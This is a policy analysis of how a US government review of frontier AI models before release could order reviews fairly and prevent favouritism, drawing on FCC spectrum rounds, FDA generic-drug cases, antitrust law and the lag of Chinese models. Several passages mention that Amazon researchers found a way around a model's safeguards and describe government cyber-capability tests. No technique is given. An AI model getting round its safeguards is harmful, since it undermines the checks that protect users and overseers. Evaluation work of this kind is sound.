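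The FCC's *Spectrum Sharing Rules for NGSO Fixed-Satellite Service Systems* (2024) explains that the first application for a satellite network outside geostationary orbit opens a "processing round" with a cut-off date for competitors. The FCC considers all applications filed by that date together. In a June 2026 notice, the FCC set a cut-off of July 6 for several frequency bands and warned that later applicants might not receive equal rights to them.

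The FCC introduced these rounds because it feared that under a first-come, first-served rule, the first satellite network in a band would shut out the rest. Recent rounds gave competitors 90 days to file, and the FCC found that short windows created a sense of scarcity that encouraged companies to apply before they had serious plans. In July 2026 it replaced the rounds with a system in which the window opens every January 1 and closes on October 31 (*Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, 2026).

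The FCC had proposed to assign each network to a round by the date it granted the licence. Operators warned that this would encourage companies to file objections just to delay a rival's licence, and the FCC kept using the filing date. For the same reason, an AI reviewer should rank companies by the date of their complete filing. If priority depended on when a review ended, every company would have a reason to dispute its rivals' test results.

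A major change to a satellite application resets its filing date. Under the model clause, replacing an AI model with a more capable version would also reset its filing date, so a company couldn't hold a place in the queue with an unfinished model.

The FCC also requires a $10 million bond from any company that receives a licence through a round, to discourage speculative filings. The bond shrinks as the company puts satellites into orbit and reaches zero when 90% of the network is in place. A bond of that size would do little to stop C from filing just to delay A, because A's lead is worth $20 million a day. A reviewer of AI models would need to require a much larger bond or, better, adopt a rule that prevents C's filing from delaying A.

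A ten-month window would be far too long for AI, where a leading model may be out of date within months. But a window of a few days would recreate the scarcity that the FCC was trying to avoid. The satellite rules also don't require companies to start service together. Networks in the same round have equal rights to the frequencies, but the FCC still expects to review a January application before an October one. The rules are a good precedent for giving companies equal status, but not for holding back a finished model until its rivals are ready.

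### Generic drug makers who file on the same day

American drug law deliberately rewards being first. *The Law of 180–Day Exclusivity* (Lietzan and Post, 2016) explains that Congress wanted makers of cheap generic drugs to challenge weak patents. The first company to apply with such a challenge can earn 180 days during which the FDA does not approve later challengers' versions of the drug.

For years the FDA gave this reward only to companies that were sued over the patent and won. According to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003), only three companies qualified between 1984 and 1998. After court decisions in 1998, a company only had to be the first to file a substantially complete application, and more than 60 companies had received the reward by mid-2003. Companies often knew the first day they could file, and their representatives began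 queuing outside an FDA building. Some camped there for more than three weeks, until the property owners banned the queues.

The FDA responded by treating every company that files on the first day as first. These companies share the 180 days, which start for all of them when any one begins selling or when a court rules against the patent. The FDA still approves each drug when it is ready, so a company approved late gets only what remains. The agency rejected lotteries because they were random, and said there was "no public health reason" to reward companies for filing minutes or seconds before a rival.

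The same reasoning applies to AI reviews, where a model that arrives at 9:00 is no safer than one that arrives at 9:05. But the FDA's rule works well partly because drug companies can all aim for the same day. A and B finish their models whenever their research allows, so a same-day rule doesn't help when they finish five days apart. The FDA also has a reason to reward speed, since a successful patent challenge brings cheaper drugs to everyone, whereas a review queue rewards speed only because the testers are busy.

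### What is scarce in an AI review

The frequencies that the FCC had set aside in each market had room for only two cellular networks, so licensing one company meant refusing another. Two AI developers, by contrast, can release models on the same afternoon, and the reviewer has to ration only its testers' time.

Even spectrum proved less scarce than it first appeared. In a 1995 report, the FCC acknowledged that having only two cellular companies per market had limited competition, and noted that it had since allocated almost three times as much spectrum to new mobile services. In recent years it has also regularly waived its satellite rounds, as networks have become better at sharing frequencies. A body that reviews AI models can avoid most of these allocation problems from the start by hiring more testers.

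The reviewer should therefore start each review as soon as the company files, if it can, and keep outside evaluators on call for busy weeks. If no team is free, it should take models in the order their filings were completed and draw lots between those completed on the same day. Each company should be free to release its model as soon as its own review ends. This order still gives A a larger lead than it earned when A and B file close together, but holding A back would make customers wait 25 days longer for A's model without getting them B's any sooner.

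### Why companies can't agree on a date themselves

A government might still want a common release date to discourage companies from cutting tests to beat a rival by a few days. Developers would risk breaking antitrust law if they arranged one among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to an article in Lawfare, a safety pause might violate Section 1 if it amounts to an agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market. A common release date agreed by developers would be that kind of agreement, even if they cared only about safety.

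Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Developers can't be sure which approach a court would take to an agreement on release dates. Another Lawfare article, from March 2026, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, possibly to avoid attracting regulators' attention. The article says legal uncertainty is likely to be greater when companies work together on unreleased models.

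Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes the Justice Department's position that sharing information can break the law even without proof of an agreement to fix prices. Two developers who told each other their planned release dates would therefore be taking a legal risk.

On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which also favours free markets, asked the agencies to create safe harbours, or categories of cooperation they would promise not to challenge, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Just Security argues that legal uncertainty already discourages useful cooperation, such as a joint response to Chinese developers that copy American models'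 abilities. A safe harbour for sharing security information would be much easier to justify than one for release dates, because release timing is central to how these companies compete.

A date set by a regulator carries less antitrust risk than one agreed between firms. In an Arizona case, two racetracks had agreed to divide the racing dates between them, and the Ninth Circuit held that antitrust law did not apply. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona later explained that the state's racing commission had in effect reviewed whether the agreement was reasonable. This protection depends on a clear state policy and active state supervision. It covers state programmes, so a federal AI reviewer would need authority from Congress.

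Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to delay a release. If they suggested a common release date today and several developers accepted it, the result could look like an agreement between the developers. A statute should let the reviewer calculate the date from a published rule, such as the day the last review in the round ends, with a limit on how long any developer has to wait. Developers would deal only with the reviewer and could still release later. The reviewer should publish the date after the filing window closes, so that developers have no reason to ask each other about it.

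## Preventing favouritism and checking for it

At the invented rate of $20 million a day, an official who moved one developer's model a week ahead of a rival's would give that developer an advantage worth $140 million. The official wouldn't have to change any test results, and the rival might never find out. In the 1980s, American drug reviewers did similar favours in exchange for a tiny fraction of that amount.

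### The generic drug scandal

In 1984, Congress made it much easier to sell generic drugs, which are cheap copies of brand-name medicines. Reaching the market early was valuable. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Mylan, a generic drug company, estimated it had lost $10 million in ibuprofen sales because it did not win the first approval.

Charles Chang ran one of the FDA branches that reviewed these drugs. In May 1989 he pleaded guilty to racketeering for accepting a trip to Hong Kong and some furniture from American Therapeutics. An executive at another company had given him $2,000 in cash, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes "Two More" FDAers Being Investigated by U.S. Attorney*. Dilip Shah, the president of Quad Pharmaceuticals, paid a total of $32,000 to Chang and two review chemists, David Brancato and Walter Kletch, according to Pink Sheet's *Par/Quad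 Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs*. Kletch's share included two $500 gift certificates, which he accepted while reviewing other Quad applications.

Chang could speed up an application just by choosing who reviewed it. He testified that he sometimes helped smaller companies by giving their applications to faster reviewers. He also told a court that he had passed information from competitors' files to American Therapeutics before the company submitted its own application.

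An official could slow a company down just as easily. Mylan testified that Chang had told his staff to "lose jackets", meaning application files, and to invent excuses for delay. Mylan's application for clonidine, a blood-pressure drug, took from November 1984 to June 1987. By Mylan's account, the application was nearly ready for approval when it went to a second reviewer, who started again. When she recommended approval, Chang left it on a shelf for two months and then gave it to a third reviewer, who also started again. Meanwhile, American Therapeutics won approval for its version.

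Mylan described some favouritism that involved no bribes. The company testified that the FDA finished reviewing Mylan's copy of Valium but held back the approval for a month so that three companies could receive theirs on the same day. In another case, an FDA employee reportedly told Mylan that the division had let a new company go first because it was small and needed the sales. Officials may have meant well both times, but Mylan still lost time.

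The FDA had an early chance to catch Chang. Marvin Seife, who ran the generic drugs division, testified that he received an anonymous tip in December 1985, told the agency's ethics office and heard nothing more. He began steering some companies' applications away from Chang, but never checked whether Chang had held up their competitors. Mylan says that it also complained to Seife and that he refused to step in.

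In 1987 Mylan hired private detectives, who searched Chang's rubbish and found evidence of the gifts. Mylan took the evidence to a House subcommittee the next year. The prosecutor told the Associated Press (*Generic Drug Industry Still Facing Fallout Of Probe*, 1992) that the case would have been difficult if Chang had been more careful about what he threw away.

The investigators also found faked tests. One company, Bolar, had emptied a brand-name drug into its own capsules, so its test compared the brand with itself. Courts eventually convicted 22 companies and 70 people, according to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014).

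Removing the culprits didn't fix the system they had exploited. The Office of Inspector General at the health department (HHS) checked again in 1991, and its *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process* found that branch chiefs still chose who reviewed each application. Some reviewers had five applications waiting and others had as many as 53, so the choice of reviewer could delay a company for months. The FDA's "first-in, first-reviewed" policy applied only within each reviewer's pile. Five applications that arrived between August and November 1990 received a first answer within 158 to 217 days, while one from September 1989 was still waiting after 599 days.

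In June 1992 the FDA began giving the oldest waiting application to the next available reviewer, and a supervisor had to approve and document any exception. It also moved the official who checked the quality of reviews out of the generics office. The clean-up had also delayed honest companies. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Has Fulfilled IG's Recommendations for Improving Generic Drug Approval Process*, the median time for a first review of an application that needed more work reached about 14 months in late 1990, then fell back to four months by July 1992.

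### National priority vouchers

A reviewer can also favour companies openly if its rules let a senior official decide which companies get faster reviews. In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, promising a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Under the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a product qualifies if it serves at least one of five national priorities. Three are medical: responding to a public health crisis, offering a breakthrough treatment and meeting a large unmet need. The other two are affordability and making drugs in the United States.

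Those last two depend largely on what the company agrees to do, not on how well its drug works. A company can earn a voucher by lowering its drug's price, which plays no part in the FDA's older priority reviews. BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security* inferred, from the FDA's announcement, that the commissioner, Marty Makary, would choose the recipients personally.

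By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, some at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern 2026). The approved drugs include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, so patients have benefited from the faster reviews.

Critics object to both the selection of companies and the speed of review. The scheme drew scrutiny over whether it favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* quotes a congressman who called it "shrouded in secrecy" and said the FDA had not answered several inquiries from Congress. Signatories to a letter published by CSPI (2026), a consumer health group, argued that some of the five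 priorities fall outside the FDA's remit and that such short reviews endanger patients. A former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

The FDA says that drugs with vouchers must meet the same legal standards as any others. Its ordinary review teams write independent recommendations, and the usual centre makes the final decision. This addresses the charge that the FDA approves drugs it should refuse, but it doesn't rule out favouritism, because a drug with a voucher can still reach patients eight months earlier than an equally good drug without one, even when both meet the standard.

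Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. According to McGovern's account of the report, career scientists now control the review timing for the nine drugs still in the programme. A company that promised to lower its prices in return for a two-month review can no longer be sure of getting one.

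### Similar openings in AI review

AI reviews give officials many of the same opportunities. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

The unpublished August framework gives companies that have heard its rules an advantage over those that haven't. Mylan says it lost its lead in ibuprofen because nobody told it that the FDA now wanted an additional study. An AI developer that wasn't at the August White House meeting could lose time in the same way. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended, but *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that various smaller companies were there as well as the large ones.

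With several officials running the reviews, a delayed company has no single person to hold responsible. Lori Trahan, a congresswoman who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A single office would help, but it isn't enough, since Mylan knew whom to complain to and still ended up hiring detectives.

The government also buys these companies' products. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that giving the government early access can help a developer win contracts, and that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon,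 so the department Anthropic is fighting in court also decides whether its next model needs a review. This doesn't prove that anyone has treated Anthropic unfairly, but a carefully designed system would avoid the arrangement.

Complaints from other companies are another risk. Amazon, whose report led to the Fable 5 suspension, had invested in Anthropic and so had reason not to harm it, but the next report might come from a direct rival with a model due out the same week. Officials should still accept such reports, since a rival's complaint exposed Chang. They should record who sent each report and when, and run the same test on the rival's own model before acting, or afterwards if the danger is too urgent to wait.

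### The case for secrecy and discretion

Forlini found it unclear why the White House kept the framework private, but there are some good reasons for secrecy. A published hacking threshold would show foreign intelligence services which attacks American officials worry about and which they know how to test for. It would also help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. Companies won't hand over unreleased models unless reviewers protect them, and the June order calls for confidentiality and intellectual property protections. Chang's leaks to American Therapeutics show what a careless or corrupt reviewer can do with a competitor's file.

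Discretion is also useful. People writing rules can't list every dangerous ability that a model might have six months later, and officials who learn of a serious flaw can't wait for a new regulation. The people who know most about cyberattacks also tend to work for intelligence agencies.

These are reasons to hide test questions, thresholds and companies' files, but much weaker reasons to hide how a company applies, who decides or how long each review took. RUSI notes that the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office a published legal basis for evaluating models and demanding access to them. The American government could also publish its procedure while keeping the tests classified.

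### Safeguards that leave the evidence closed

The easiest protection against favouritism is to publish dates. For each model, the reviewer would list when the company filed, when testing began and ended, and every day the review clock was stopped, without revealing any test results. Because a developer may not want rivals to know that a new model is coming, the reviewer could wait to publish the dates until the model goes on sale, or until day 90 if it is still in review. The dates wouldn't show why a review was delayed, but a company could use them to check whether it had waited longer than its competitors.

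Random assignment is also compatible with secrecy. The FDA's 1992 rule took the choice of reviewer away from branch chiefs, with exceptions for matters such as conflicts of interest and special expertise. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests something similar for outside evaluators. An agency would rate them, and in high-stakes cases it could assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. With only two or three government teams, though, there isn't much to randomise.

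Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest steps aside. An AI tester should not review a company if they recently worked there, own shares in it or are being offered a job by it. Anthropic's framework asks outside evaluators to disclose such ties and suggests cooling-off periods after they leave. Finding enough testers is difficult because many of the best will have worked for one of the few companies they would be testing, and only some will have the security clearance to see a classified benchmark.

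When a whole department has a conflict of interest, recusing individual officials can't help, so a better rule would move the decision to another department. For instance, if a developer is in court against the Pentagon, the Commerce Department could use the NSA's technical results to decide whether the developer's model is covered. The president would have to amend the June order to allow this.

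### Safeguards that need someone to read the evidence

Written reasons for an extension can come in two versions, a classified one that describes the danger in full and a public one that gives the general type of hazard, the number of extra days and the name of the official who approved them. However, Mylan alleged that Chang had told reviewers to fabricate excuses, and a dishonest official could likewise invent a plausible cyber risk. Somebody outside the review team therefore has to read the classified version and compare it with those written about other companies.

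A separate appeal body could do this. It might have three members with security clearances who do not report to the reviewers. They would have five working days to decide whether an extension was justified, and could shorten it but not declare a model safe. A developer may still be afraid to appeal if it will have to submit another model for review in a few months. On the day that Barr Laboratories testified against the FDA in 1989, an inspector arrived at its main factory. This may have been a coincidence, but John Dingell, who chaired the subcommittee hearing the testimony, demanded a list of the employees who had known about the inspection in advance. An appeal body should also track how long a company's reviews take after it complains.

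Courts can handle classified evidence because a judge can read it in private, but a company that can't see the evidence is at a disadvantage in answering it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a case about the screening of foreign investments, the D.C. Circuit held that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. A statute on AI reviews could guarantee at least the same right.

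A bigger problem is that courts are slow. Anthropic had already sued over the supply-chain designation by June, and the appeals court didn't rule until late September, so the case lasted longer than the 90-day maximum suggested for a review. The result also depended on the court. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but the appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law. Judges may deter flagrant abuse, but they are unlikely to rule in time to protect a firm's lead of a few weeks.

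### The limits in Anthropic's framework

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit the power to block dangerous models. Under one of them, an agency could act only on four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed and published the required documents and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
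- the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

One option would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. Another would require it to seek remedies in court. In an emergency it could impose a remedy provisionally, but the remedy would lapse unless a court upheld it in time. A third option would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and would give developers a fast route to judicial review.

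These limits suit classified work fairly well, because most of the evidence would be in documents that developers and evaluators publish. But if an intelligence agency knew of a danger the evaluator had missed, officials confined to the four violations could not use that knowledge to stop the release. Anthropic presents the limits as options that lawmakers can combine, so Congress could add an exception for secret intelligence and require a judge to approve each use.

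The framework does less to prevent delay. One remedy would bar a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected a violation, and someone would have to agree that the correction was complete. An official who took six weeks to do this for one company and six days for another could reverse their order of release without breaking any of the four limits. The delayed company could object under the same-standards rule, but it would need dates and records to make its case. The framework also would not have prevented the suspension of Fable 5 unless Congress had limited the use of export controls.

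### A test for bias

With published dates, anyone can check whether one firm's reviews take unusually long. Suppose five firms each file four models a year, making 20 reviews, and review lengths have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15 days. One firm's average over four reviews will differ from the average of the other 16 by luck alone. The standard error of this gap is:

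15 × √(1/4 + 1/16) = 15 × 0.559 = 8.4 days

Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 16 days (1.96 × 8.4), only about 5% of the time. If firm A's reviews take at least 16 days longer on average than everyone else's, chance is an unlikely explanation. By then A has lost 64 days over the year, worth about $1.3 billion at the invented rate.

This threshold is right if someone suspected A before looking at the data. An auditor who checks all five firms has a more than 20% chance of finding at least one gap that large by luck, so they should raise the threshold to about 22 days.

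The test also misses a lot of real bias. Suppose officials quietly add ten days to every one of A's reviews:

| Years of records | Gap needed to make chance unlikely | Chance of detecting a steady ten-day bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 days | 22% |
| 2 | 12 days | 39% |
| 5 | 7 days | 76% |

In five years the officials, the tests and perhaps some of the firms will have changed. A single well-timed delay is even harder to detect. If officials hold A's most important model for an extra 40 days and treat its other three normally, A's average rises by only ten days, though the delay may have cost it $800 million.

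The 16-day figure also assumes that average review times roughly follow a bell curve. This may not hold for averages of only four reviews, because under the two-phase design most reviews would end on day 30 and a few near day 90. The auditor could instead compare A's average with the average of each of the 4,845 possible groups of four among the 20 reviews. If fewer than one in 40 of these groups has an average at least as long as A's, luck is again an unlikely explanation.

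A difference in review times that is too large to be chance still doesn't prove favouritism. The congressional watchdog GAO (1996) found that a drug's priority and its maker's experience both affected how quickly the FDA decided. A new AI developer might likewise have longer reviews because it answers questions slowly or because its models are more dangerous. Equal average review times don't prove fairness either, because a firm whose models are the safest and easiest to test should have shorter reviews than the others.

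### What case-by-case records add

After the drug scandal, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Management Information* (1992) compared companies that had applied to sell the same drug. Two firms applied to sell albuterol, an asthma medicine, within ten days of each other. One waited 350 days for approval and the other 1,004. For trazodone, an antidepressant, the waits were 451 and 1,700 days. The inspectors picked these pairs because the gaps were extreme. They thought favouritism was possible but couldn't tell, because the FDA's system recorded the total wait and not how long the agency and the company had each taken over each step.

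An AI reviewer should keep a log of those steps from the start. If A's review lasts 46 days and B's lasts 30, the log might show that A spent nine of the 16 extra days repairing its servers and that testers spent the other seven on a test they had skipped for B. A is responsible for the repair time, but the reviewers have to explain the additional test. The log should also name everyone who worked on the model, who approved each extension and which outsiders contacted the team about it.

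Records can reveal favouritism in a single case, whereas an average takes years to become convincing. If Mylan's account is right, a log of its clonidine application would have shown that it went through three reviewers, that the review restarted twice, and that nobody worked on it for two months. Reviewers should log each event on the day it happens and send a copy to an inspector with a security clearance, because an official willing to lose a file could also lose the only copy of its log.

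## Handling models and countries outside the review

The bias tests above compare reviewed companies with one another, so they can't detect an advantage for a company that never has to file. If B's model is outside the scheme, a 30-day review shortens A's lead over B by 30 days, even if officials treat every reviewed company identically. Under the framework that followed Executive Order 14409, B might be a small firm, a foreign firm or a developer that publishes its model's weights.

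### Open-weight models

According to Axios, the August framework's exemption for open-weight models comes with an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts them after their release.

This exemption could help open-weight developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If only closed models have to wait, a 30-day wait would reduce the gap customers see to about three months, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to about one. The closed developer can still use its own model while it waits, so the delay hurts its research less than its sales.

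Chinese companies would gain most from an American exemption for open models. In August, Fortune (2026) reported, citing figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that Chinese labs had produced the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of the year so far. The exemption would therefore apply largely to American companies' Chinese rivals, whether or not the White House intended that.

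The exemption could also hurt open-weight developers if customers prefer models that the government has examined. RUSI calls early government access a possible "moat" for the companies that provide it. Under OpenAI's plan for federal legislation, an open-weight developer that couldn't get a recognised evaluation might lose federal agencies as customers.

So far, price seems to matter more to customers than approval. The chief executive of Kong, a software company, told Axios that open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive" (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In the same article, Mozilla's technology chief estimated that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. But this evidence is a weak test of the second argument, because the government publishes no list of reviewed models for customers to consult.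 Letting open-weight developers volunteer for review would remove the disadvantage of lacking approval, but it would not settle whether review should be mandatory for them.

The safety case for including open-weight models in the review is stronger than the competitive case. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Any review therefore has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

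The release of Kimi K3 suggests a way to handle models outside the review. Moonshot AI, its Chinese developer, released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined it in between and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

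The results were mildly reassuring, but the testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also could not have stopped publication if the results had been worse.

A rule could make that interval longer and more useful. An open-weight developer would first put its model through the same review as a closed model of equal capability. It could then sell access to the model on its own servers, and publish the weights 30 days later if nobody had found a serious flaw. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards within days of its launch, so a month of ordinary use may well reveal flaws that testers missed. The developer would earn money during that month, but people who want to run the model on their own computers would have to wait.

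### How far Chinese models trail

A developer that has to wait 30 days will ask how much of its lead over China it would lose. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and cited American export controls as one of the causes.

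| Estimate | Gap | Share of the gap used up by a 30-day review | Share used up by a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months | 25% | 74% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months | 14% | 42% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 8 months | 12% | 37% |
| Ahmed, upper estimate, November 2026 | 9 months | 11% | 33% |

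By any of these estimates, a 30-day review leaves American developers most of their lead. A 90-day review is harder to defend on these grounds, especially if the smallest estimate is right.

Other evidence suggests that the gap is closing. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap between the two countries at about 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage is hard to convert into days, because the last few points on a test can take much longer to gain than the first.

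The gap also depends heavily on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The joint test found K3 well behind in those capabilities, although its release ten weeks after his estimate had seemed to refute it.

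Under the American scheme, officials delay a model's release because of its hacking ability, where Chinese developers are far behind, but the delay applies to everything the model does. An American company might lose 30 days of sales in web design, where it has no comparable lead.

### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

In 2026, while officials limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organisations, businesses were getting around the restrictions by using Chinese models, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast reports that Chinese models received 46.4% of the tokens sent through OpenRouter and American models 35.7%.

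However, Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter. On June 16, Fortune (2026) reported that the platform's four most-used models the previous week had all come from Chinese companies. The suspension of Fable 5 began only on the Friday evening of that week.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, reports weekly OpenRouter figures. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, the Chinese developer Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7% with its GLM models, and the post concludes that GLM took business from Anthropic.

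The post's table makes that doubtful. The five Chinese companies it lists had a combined 67.6% in the week of Fable's release and 65.8% two weeks later. GLM's gain therefore seems to have come largely from other Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. OpenAI gained 1.6 percentage points, and companies too small for the table, some of which may also be Chinese, gained almost five.

GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, four days after the suspension began, and cost a tenth as much as Fable, so it would probably have attracted customers even without the suspension. OpenRouter's users also switch models far more easily than most businesses do, and Anthropic gained customers over the same months, according to Ramp's count of paying companies. The suspension may have cost Anthropic some developers' traffic, but there is little sign that it moved customers to Chinese models overall.

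Governments may be slower to respond, but their responses may last longer. RUSI argues that American restrictions could push other countries towards open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A country that switches because of one suspension won't switch back when it ends three weeks later.

### Small developers and the cost of crossing a threshold

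Axios' sources expected the August framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Exempting small firms is reasonable if their models are less dangerous, but any threshold suddenly raises costs for a company that crosses it.

Anthropic's proposed framework covers companies that meet two conditions. A company must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that meets only one condition has no duties under the framework.

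A company that meets both must publish a safety framework and certify each year that it complies with it. It must issue a risk report at least every six months, and a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) whenever it releases a materially more capable model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It must also engage an independent evaluator, run a security programme and regularly hire or assign people to attack its own defences. California and New York law already requires safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

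If the duties cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 4% of revenue from a company with $500 million in annual sales and 0.04% from one with $50 billion. If the smaller company keeps ten cents of each extra dollar of sales, it would need another $200 million in sales to cover the cost of crossing the threshold.

That might persuade a slow-growing company to stay at $490 million. It would hardly affect a typical frontier developer, because a company that doubles its revenue every year goes from $490 million to $500 million in 11 days. The threshold is more likely to matter to investors deciding whether to fund a new competitor.

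Anthropic's framework sets no waiting period. If a government attached a 30-day review to the framework's revenue and research-spending cut-offs, a company earning $501 million would have to wait 30 days to release the same model that a company earning $499 million could release immediately. A company earning $400 million and spending $900 million on research could train the most dangerous model in the world and still be exempt.

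The revenue cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. An earlier Anthropic proposal set it at around $100 million, according to PPC Land, so a company earning $300 million would have moved from covered to exempt when the proposal changed. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

A better rule would treat the paperwork and the review separately. The requirement to file reports and certificates could depend on the size of the company, with perhaps a year to comply after a company passes the size threshold. Whether a model needs a review before release should depend only on the model. The government could pay for the testing, as it does with CAISI, so that the main burden on a small company would be the wait.

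### Delayed releases in the EU and Britain

Other countries' rules can also change when customers get a model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to their release in the United States.

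The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and Britain separately. They tentatively attributed 56 of these (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection law was the biggest regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the study ended.

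The longest wait for a leading model was fairly short. Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world when Anthropic released it, and its web version reached the EU 71 days after the United States, though EU developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. Britain never waited for the highest-ranked model.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that the researchers blame the delays on aggressive enforcement in the EU and on regulators who were slow to explain how the law applied to language models. In most of these cases, no official was holding a model back for a timed review. A company that doesn't know whether a release is legal may wait longer than a fixed review would have taken.

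The delays also affected companies unequally. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, the highest rates of the four companies. A law worded the same for everyone can therefore delay one company far more than its competitors. Regulators were not necessarily biased, since Meta may have used more personal data or been more cautious.

The problem had faded by 2026. In the first five months of that year, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now hinder European access more than European regulation does.

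### American tests before British ones

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a second explanation, "Because they're American companies".

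On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

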